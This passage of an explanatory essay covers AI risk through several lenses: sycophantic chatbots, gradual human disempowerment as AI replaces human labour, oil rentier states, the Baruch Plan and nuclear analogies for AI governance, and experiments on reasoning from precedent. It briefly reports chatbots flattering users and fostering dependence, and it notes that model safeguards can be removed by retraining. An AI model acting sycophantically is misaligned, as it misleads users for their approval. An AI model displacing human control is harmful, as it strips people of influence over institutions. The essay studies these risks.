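Chatbots may also influence people without being told to persuade them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers more highly and trusted it more. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval could therefore unintentionally make people a little more selfish while pleasing them. This is probably the closest the experiments come to showing value corruption, although willingness to apologise after one conversation is very different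 from a settled value.

Short experiments would probably miss the kind of change that La Ferrara and colleagues found. If researchers gave 1,000 Brazilian women access to Globo, kept it from another 1,000, and counted births for a year, they could expect about 94 births in the first group and 100 in the second. Chance alone would often produce a gap that size. Economists could detect the effect only because they had census records for millions of women over two decades, and because Globo had reached some towns years before others. AI systems reached most of the world's internet users within a few years, and people who still avoid them differ from everyone else in many other ways. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but only for about four weeks, which is far too short to learn whether ChatGPT changes what people value.

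## Oil wealth, voting rights and governments that need their people

AI might change what people want through persuasion, but governments and companies could also lose much of their reason to care what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this passive form of loss of control could happen without a revolt or a sudden takeover. They think institutions have treated people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, that need would fade, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

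Mass armies and taxation seem to have won people political rights, and governments that depend on oil revenue are more often autocratic. Researchers have tested the claim about oil much more thoroughly.

### How people could stop mattering

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have an influence that requires no deliberate action and matters at least as much. An economy that runs on human labour has to keep workers alive, trained and reasonably willing. This influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

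In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60 percent for more than a century. Most production therefore relies on people as workers and serves them as consumers. A café serves its customers because they have money, which they earn mostly by working. If AI did the work more cheaply, that income would go to the AI's owners, and firms would produce more for those owners and for one another. People might still grow richer for a while as their share of the economy shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms would outbid people for land and energy until some people could not afford necessities. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster competitors.

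The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a sect that starves its members dies out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea in circulation regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example, "Sydney", the moody persona that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. Some unrelated models now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

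Governments need people for money, force and administration. A long general strike could bankrupt a government that gets 90 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages and shopping, but it would cost very little to one that gets 90 percent from a tax on six AI companies. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, as some did in the failed Soviet coup of 1991, but automated forces might not. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research on local governments in China that bought AI facial recognition after unrest and then had less unrest.

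When one institution fails, a healthy one may not be able to make up for it. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep those taxes low, much as tobacco firms spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes.

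Carvalho, an Oxford economist whose paper came out the same week, reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that feudal lords were brutal but needed other people to grow their food. Owners of advanced AI and robots might need nobody, and could let public schools and pensions lapse. He presents this as an unlikely worst case. In it, a small elite keeps control of AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even the elite could lose control.

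### Rowers and conscripts

The idea that fighting earns people political power is very old. An Athenian writer of the fifth century BC, whom scholars call the Old Oligarch, disliked democracy but thought it made sense in Athens. He thought it fair for the poor to have more say than the rich, because they rowed the warships that made the city powerful. Around 483 BC, Athens began building a fleet of 200 triremes, the standard warship. Each needed 170 rowers, so the full fleet needed 34,000. Over the next few decades, reformers stripped an aristocratic council of most of its powers and began paying jurors, which let poor men serve.

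The history fits the theory only in part. Cleisthenes had set up the main democratic institutions about 25 years before Athens had a large fleet. Many of the rowers were resident foreigners, who did not get the vote. Athens paid for the ships with silver from a rich strike at Laurion, so its democracy owed a good deal to resource wealth. In 404 BC, Athens lost its war with Sparta and was left with only twelve warships, and an oligarchy took over with Spartan support. Democrats recovered the city the next year, even though Athens still had almost no fleet.

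Britain in 1918 is the standard modern case. Before the First World War about 60 percent of British men could vote in parliamentary elections, and no women could. Conscription began in 1916. The Representation of the People Act of February 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from the age of 19, and to women over 30 who met a property test. The electorate grew from under 8 million to more than 21 million. Parliament made the link between military service and the vote fairly explicit by taking the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

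Women's suffrage is harder to explain this way. Many of the British women who had filled shells in munitions factories were under 30 and had to wait until 1928 for the vote. French women did similar war work, but the French Senate rejected women's suffrage in 1922, and women did not win the vote until 1944. Women in New Zealand had won it in 1893, in peacetime. The war probably helped British campaigners win a vote they had already sought for decades.

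Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers had to bargain with their subjects to get men and money for war. Carvalho instead follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think European elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. The two explanations overlap, since a strike threatens elites only if they need the strikers' labour. But a crowd can storm a palace even if nobody needs its labour, so on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, people without jobs would keep some power until a government could reliably suppress them.

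A ruler's need for people does not by itself give them rights. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, but gave them no rights because the owners could force them to work. People's ability to withhold what a ruler needs seems to matter more than the need itself.

### Oil money and autocracy

A rentier state is funded largely by income from resources such as oil and has little need to tax its citizens. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews research on how such income affects politics. In one comparison of 104 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or in their first year of independence, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic since 1960. Countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic from 1960 to 1979, but after 1979 those without it were almost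 three times as likely to do so. A meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov, which pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies, also found that oil had a nontrivial negative effect on democracy.

The effect is narrower than the phrase "resource curse" suggests. Researchers don't find it consistently for minerals other than oil. Oil helps autocrats stay in power, but studies disagree about whether it weakens existing democracies, and some find that it makes them more stable.

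Most explanations start with taxes. A ruler with oil revenue can keep taxes low and spend freely, so fewer people demand a say. In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people monitored officials more when they were led to think of public money as their taxes, but not when they thought of it as a windfall. Oil can also pay for a larger police force, or make office so profitable that leaders try harder to keep it. Nobody has cleanly separated these explanations, and only the tax explanation concerns a government's need for its people.

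Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries with each other can mislead. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tracked each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or other minerals, 8 tended to become less democratic as their reliance on resources grew. Another 19 tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that resources do not promote authoritarianism and may even help democracy.

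Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the country histories had no control group, unlike the Indian study, which had villages without cable television. Countries with and without oil both became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but those without it changed further and faster, so a rise in an oil state's democracy score doesn't show that oil did no harm.

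Andersen and Ross also argue that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Before then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as producers.

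The estimated effect on any one country is modest. About $2,600 more oil income per person, which is one standard deviation, lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because their model includes democracies, where oil has no average effect. Even so, they calculate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states.

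Andersen and Ross make the stronger case in this exchange, mainly because of the control group. They admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change, and researchers who can choose the year of a break have more chances to find one. But their result holds for a range of break years in the 1980s, and reverse causation is unlikely, since oil companies explore less in badly governed countries. The long-run level of oil income seems to matter more than its fluctuations. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* argues that in a country with an established oil industry, even large swings in revenue have little political effect.

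### Norway and the Gulf

Norway is the most famous exception. When companies found a large oilfield in its waters in 1969, all its adults had been able to vote for more than fifty years, and it already had independent courts and an honest civil service. The state taxed the oil heavily and put most of the money into a fund, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return. Norwegians still pay some of the highest taxes in the world, and their government has never relied mainly on oil money.

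Like Norway before oil, today's democracies have elections and courts in place before any large income from AI arrives. This is probably the most reassuring part of the oil evidence. However, Norway's government still needed its people after the oil money came, because oil cannot teach children, police a street or run a tax office, and most of the country's economy still depends on people's work. AI might do all these things, so it could reduce a government's dependence on its people much further than oil has anywhere.

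The Gulf monarchies show how people fare when a government has little need of their taxes. Most Saudis and Omanis are comfortable by world standards. They get a share of the oil money through public jobs, free health care and subsidies, but have little say in how their rulers govern, which looks like relative disempowerment. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

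The Gulf also poses a problem for the theory. Foreigners make up more than 80 percent of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have no vote and the authorities can deport them. Citizens, whose labour these states need much less, get most of the benefits. Rulers may share wealth with citizens out of loyalty or religious duty, motives that could survive automation, or because they fear unrest.

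### Whether rights outlive the need

Many rights have outlasted the circumstances that helped produce them. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and lowered the voting age to 18 in 1969. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, but politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI systems, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The newsletter essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that representation depends much on taxation, but accepts that people have power over a system that needs them to turn up for work.

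Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but think politicians might come to rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out, until the choice between candidates made little difference. When Britain stopped needing conscripts, it still needed workers and taxpayers, and its army still consisted of people who could refuse to fire on a crowd. No democracy has stopped depending on its people in all these ways at once. The survival of rights after conscription is encouraging, but it doesn't tell us how rights would fare if governments no longer needed their people for any of this. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* similarly argues that parties, courts and civil society draw their strength from material conditions that AI could remove.

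The people who own AI systems might also keep control of them. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader said he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, yet companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway. AI-run companies might do the same. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost its power to industrialists. But many aristocrats stayed rich, and most people would happily accept that kind of disempowerment.

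Most people have few shares, however, and owners might stop trading with them. In Carvalho's example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer needs customers or staff, and because it buys and sells nothing, the state has no transactions to tax. If ownership does keep some people in control, power will probably be extremely concentrated.

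*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the more basic objection that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared human aims might make better decisions and give people more effective control over events. Refusing to hand decisions over could therefore be a grave mistake. The paper also argues that people could deal with problems as they appeared.

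Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests, but they think it is not enough for each system to serve its own user. Suppose every company and every citizen has a loyal AI adviser. The company's adviser correctly tells it to replace its staff, because its competitors will. The worker's adviser correctly says that no similar job exists and that a strike would fail. Even with honest advice on both sides, the workers lose their income and influence. Good advisers might help people agree on a remedy, but they would have to agree while they could still enforce it.

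Voters may resist sooner than Kulveit and colleagues fear. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters who lose their jobs during a boom will be furious at being shut out of it, and may stop the boom from happening at all. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* is less hopeful. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions already work well enough for people to notice a problem and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are somewhat aligned with people, but several of their remedies do need institutions that respond to warnings.

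### Taxing AI

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) warns that AI's effects on labour and capital may strain democracy without new policies, and that concentrated investment gives technology firms more reason to try to capture their regulators. Carvalho recommends using competition policy to limit how much economic control any company can accumulate. He also recommends choosing some legislators by lot and having rich countries outside the United States build their own AI systems.

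*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The oil evidence supports acting soon but also raises a problem for the tax. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, and it seems to have begun helping autocrats stay in power once their governments took the money. A large tax on AI could likewise turn a government into a rentier state, while leaving the profits untaxed would strengthen the AI companies.

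Norway avoided the first danger by saving most of its oil revenue and continuing to tax its citizens. A democracy could adopt a similar rule for AI revenue now, while its politicians still depend on taxpayers. But this works only while people earn wages that the government can tax. If AI took most of their jobs, the government would have to spend its AI revenue on supporting them, and it would have little other revenue.

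## Nuclear weapons as a precedent for governing AI

A country can tax AI on its own, but limiting how powerful its AI systems become is much harder, because a rival that sets no limits may overtake it. People looking for a precedent for limits that rivals could agree on usually turn to nuclear weapons.

A bomb has no goals, so people cite nuclear history mainly to argue about what governments should do with a technology that could kill millions when each fears that its rivals will get it first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that accidents with bombs are probably easier to manage than accidents with AI, because bombs are not complex, adaptive systems. Since warheads have no goals, a nuclear treaty succeeds if it keeps them in their silos, whereas a treaty on AI might also have to deal with a system that works against it.

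### What researchers have borrowed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without closely examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

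These rules suit a review of lessons, but they create a selection effect. Someone who studied nuclear history and found few lessons in it for AI might never have written a paper that qualified. The review is therefore a poor guide to how often borrowing from nuclear history helps, though it gives a good picture of what people have borrowed.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, starting with the early years of a powerful technology. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord described how Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs. He concludes that an AI developer shouldn't put off safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system. Even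 with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, he argues, the developer's main ideas would leak, and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for that work.

Researchers in international security have mostly borrowed deterrence theory. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could discourage one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centres it would require. Stafford and colleagues combined models of an arms race and a patent race, and found that investing in safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict the supply of chips and other inputs to non-members.

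Work on international institutions for AI often starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Most researchers who examine an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful and thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than the checks that worked in nuclear arms control, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

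Researchers working on domestic AI safety borrow from the regulation of nuclear power rather than weapons. Akash Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below a preset threshold, as nuclear regulators require of reactor operators. Others have looked at nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps the damages and requires insurance. Hatz finds this work on nuclear power the most optimistic part of the literature. That isn't surprising, since most AI, like a reactor, is a commercial product that a single government can license.

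Critics of the nuclear analogy usually list ways AI differs from a bomb. Hatz replies that researchers use the analogy for at least three purposes that don't require a close resemblance: as a vocabulary for strategic competition, as a warning about policies that failed, and as a way to make radical proposals easier to discuss.

Warnings are the most convincing of these uses of the nuclear analogy, because the differences between nuclear weapons and AI can also be instructive. Working out why an IAEA for AI would struggle helps governments identify what a better agency would need. The vocabulary is useful too, although a word like "deterrence" can bring with it assumptions about who can threaten whom. The analogy is less convincing as support for radical proposals. American officials once seriously considered giving up their atomic monopoly, which shows that a government can propose such a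 thing, but they never gave it up.

### The plan to put the atom under world control

In early 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. Their technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, decided that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

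The design made cheating easier to recognise. Only the Authority would be allowed to run enrichment plants, so finding one run by anyone else would be enough to show a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for, as they would if countries could run their own.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch revised the plan to return mining and refining to private industry, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no great power could veto the punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after an adequate system of control was working. *Time* magazine reported that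 delegates warmly approved of the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out how to check on one another. The veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, each side was asking the other to take the main risk first.

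In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Soviet cables published by the Wilson Center in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Molotov and Stalin followed the talks closely. In November, after the Americans complained that the Soviet proposals did not cover international control, Stalin approved an extra point on inspection. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his attention to the wording doesn't show that he wanted an agreement.

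The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on its report that December. Ten of its twelve members supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council.) The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

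### Why it failed, and what people conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to sink the Baruch Plan. One was the order of its steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, and Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that this was like asking an opponent to show his cards before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their research and their uranium. The United States could have learned about both, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs.

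To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb factory, inspectors would have had to travel almost anywhere in the country, and they would have learned a great deal that was useful for planning an attack on it. More limited inspections could have missed the factory. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without looking to Stalin like a threat to his survival. An AI treaty could run into the same problem if inspectors could confirm what a system was capable of only by learning how to build it.

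Many American officials also saw no urgent need for a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. In 1948 he compared the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb the next year.

Stalin probably would not have accepted any version of the plan. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. Oppenheimer agreed that Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the plan failed, but he also faulted the American side. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that he called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

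The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy might not have lasted even if countries had signed a treaty. It depended on controlling good uranium ore, which experts then thought was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more, and controlling every mine was no longer practical. Proposals to govern AI through chips face a similar risk. If developers learn to train dangerous systems on fewer or older chips, a treaty that covers only the newest chips will not apply to those systems.

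People have drawn conflicting lessons for AI from this one failure:

- The blogger behind Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that international agreements are hard to reach, especially with dictatorships.
- Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, blame a proposal that seemed to lock in one country's lead. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.
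- The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, recommends narrower deals. It points to the arms limitation talks of the 1970s, in which each side could monitor the other from outside its territory instead of relying on inspectors.
- Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants to try again. Guerreschi thinks a better way of negotiating the treaty could succeed where Baruch failed, and his group is trying to reach people with influence over Donald Trump.

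Guerreschi's lesson fits the history least well. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that it would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's early death or two superpowers of equal strength. ControlAI's lesson has more support, although the talks of the 1970s limited the growth of arsenals without doing much to shrink them. The talks also came after 25 years in which the superpowers had no such agreement and nearly went to war over Cuba. An AI agreement that takes as long may come too late.

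Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how officials reasoned and giving less weight to their failure.

### Bombs and AI models compared

Several features of nuclear weapons made them easier to control than AI is likely to be, and others made them harder.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
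|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which require large plants | Advanced chips, which few companies can make |
| Visible tests | Explosions that other countries can detect | Training runs that look like other work in a data centre |
| Demonstrated catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing comparable |
| Ownership | Governments, in the early decades | Mostly private companies |
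| Civilian value | Unclear in the 1940s | Already large, across many industries |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them |

The difference that most weakens the analogy is probably that AI models are easy to copy. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. A Russian translation helped Soviet scientists in early 1946, but they still needed more than three years to build reactors and produce the material for a bomb. Someone who obtains the files of a finished AI model can skip the equivalent stage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that people can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. Controls on chips can slow the development of new models, but they don't remove copies of existing ones.

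Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. They are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so governments have some leverage over them that they lack over data or ideas. But chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and far more businesses need them than ever needed plutonium. Strict limits on chips would therefore cost the economy much more than the Baruch Plan's limits on nuclear materials would have.

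Private ownership may matter less than the critics suggest. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can, within hours, stop a company from offering a model. However, a government's power over its own companies doesn't reassure other governments that fear how it will use that power.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that rivals may have more to lose from limiting AI than from limiting nuclear weapons. Once a country is sure that it could retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads bring it little extra security, so it gives up little by agreeing to a limit. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI. If a more capable system is always worth having, each side will find any limit hard to accept and will have a continuing reason to cheat.

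### What other precedents recommend

The choice of historical analogy can determine the policy before anyone examines AI itself. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

Engineers and companies set most of the internet's technical standards through voluntary bodies. Vermeer thinks this model may suit AI that poses minimal risks. The nuclear model may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes a lot of resources to build and use, and depends on equipment that governments can monitor.

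The history of encryption is mainly a warning for governing AI. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Programmers abroad could write their own, and businesses needed it for online trade, so by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Vermeer advises caution about repeating that approach with AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, and thinks genetic engineering might be a better guide for such AI. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met in California the next year and agreed on precautions that later shaped official guidelines.

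Suppose a small AI model could run on a laptop and help an amateur design a dangerous virus. A nuclear-style agency would have no scarce equipment to inspect, and an export ban would probably fail, as it did for encryption. Governments and scientists might instead follow the biologists' example and agree on what developers should leave out of such models and which laboratory orders suppliers should check. But that approach relies on a professional community whose members mostly know one another and want to keep their funding, while AI developers are competing for much larger sums.

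Vermeer sensibly matches each precedent to a type of AI instead of looking for one that fits them all. This requires knowing how risky, expensive and controllable a system is before choosing the precedent. People disagree about those properties, and studying the history of uranium can't resolve those disagreements.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reaches a similar result with different cases. He uses nuclear technology to argue for audits and export controls, the Industrial Revolution to argue for retraining and competition policy, and earlier waves of computing to predict that a few companies will dominate production. Even people who agree on the nuclear analogy can draw on different parts of it. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter, an uncertain chain of disruptions to global systems, rather than to the sudden blast of nuclear war. That comparison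 would direct more attention to the resilience of systems such as food and finance, and less to who has the most powerful AI system.

### Hiroshima and the limits of borrowing

A common objection to nuclear-style agreements on AI is that no event like Hiroshima has frightened governments into making them. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, accepts that AI has had no such event. But she considers it "too simple" to say that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not prevent that spread, and the IAEA was not founded until 1957, more than a decade after the bombings.

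The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped radical proposals get a hearing in 1946, but they also led Stalin to speed up his bomb project and Britain to restart its own. A disaster involving AI could likewise persuade governments that they need the technology before their enemies get it, so a "warning shot" might not lead to a treaty.

Röhrlich also disputes the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was, and governments had to negotiate it. They adopted the controls that enough states would accept, which were not always the most secure. This makes the lack of a clear line in AI less discouraging, but it also suggests that any AI treaty will have gaps.

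Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace offered countries help with civilian nuclear energy in return for promises not to build weapons. It had several purposes besides safety, and Röhrlich describes it as partly an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order. Summerscales notes that some countries, including India, later used the help they received to develop weapons, an awkward precedent for Chips for Peace.

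The political scientist Julia Morse cautioned against copying existing institutions for AI in her 2025 Oxford Martin School talk, *Back to the future?*. She argued that each governing body reflects particular political opportunities and constraints, many of which don't fit AI well. For example, countries accepted IAEA inspectors partly because they wanted reactors that only a few suppliers could provide. An AI agency would need to offer something equally attractive, which is difficult when companies already sell access to their models and some release them for free. Without such an offer, few countries might have a reason to admit the agency's inspectors, even if it copied the IAEA's rules.

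### Nuclear precedents in 2026

Even so, the nuclear comparison has won out over its rivals and now appears throughout government rhetoric, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds one part of the comparison helpful, because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might harm millions. But releasing a model also puts its capabilities in other people's hands, which has no nuclear equivalent.

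At the United Nations, people use the same history to argue for restraint. In July 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for worldwide controls on AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Global Issues reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). In September a diplomat hoping to succeed him said governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

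The controls she wants to imitate are weakening. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, and nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. Perry World House nevertheless thinks that governments may find it easier to agree on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on most other questions about either technology. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They promised far less than Baruch had asked for, but the agreement didn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

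Officials can cite the Manhattan Project to argue for winning a race or the Non-Proliferation Treaty to argue for preventing one. We can't tell from nuclear history alone whether such precedents change officials' minds or only help them defend choices they have already made. Psychologists have studied this question in policymakers.

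## Experiments on how people reason from the past

An experimenter can test whether precedents sway people's judgement by giving them the same problem and changing only what reminds them of the past.

### Munich and Vietnam in an invented crisis

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students a description of an invented crisis, in which an aggressive state was threatening a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. One version contained details that recalled the Second World War. Refugees fled in boxcars, and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and expected a "blitzkrieg". Another version recalled Vietnam. Its refugees fled in small boats, and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

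The students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, even though its hints, such as the name of a meeting room, had no bearing on whether to defend a country. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of the hints' effect.

Gilovich also asked more experienced people, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Coaches judge players for a living, so expertise doesn't seem to protect much against the effect. But all three groups were small, so the results are better evidence that irrelevant reminders can affect judgement than of how large the effect is. A briefing that calls an AI laboratory "the new Los Alamos" might push readers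 towards nuclear-style policies before anyone has argued for them.

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested how 4,444 Americans responded to explicit appeals to history. In one scenario, set in 2030, China invades Taiwan and the US president responds with force. Some participants also read that the president had cited the Munich Agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In another scenario, the president blockades a Chinese base in Panama, with or without mentioning the Cuban Missile Crisis. Across three experiments, citing a precedent raised by 7.4 percentage points the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy.

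The precedent had an even larger effect on the president's reputation, raising the share of participants with a favourable view of his competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points. Precedents may therefore persuade partly by making the speaker look well informed. Someone who warns about AI by describing the Mamluks could get that benefit even if the comparison is poor.

However, people found the president's decision about equally convincing whether he cited Munich or advice from the Defense and State Departments. They found it less convincing when he cited his gut feeling. People also seem to have noticed whether a precedent supported the policy. In a third scenario, the president bombed Iran's nuclear sites and cited Vietnam or the Philippine-American War to explain why he was not overthrowing its government. Those wars were reasons to avoid an occupation but not reasons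 to bomb anything, and mentioning them had no clear effect.

### Deciding who plays whom

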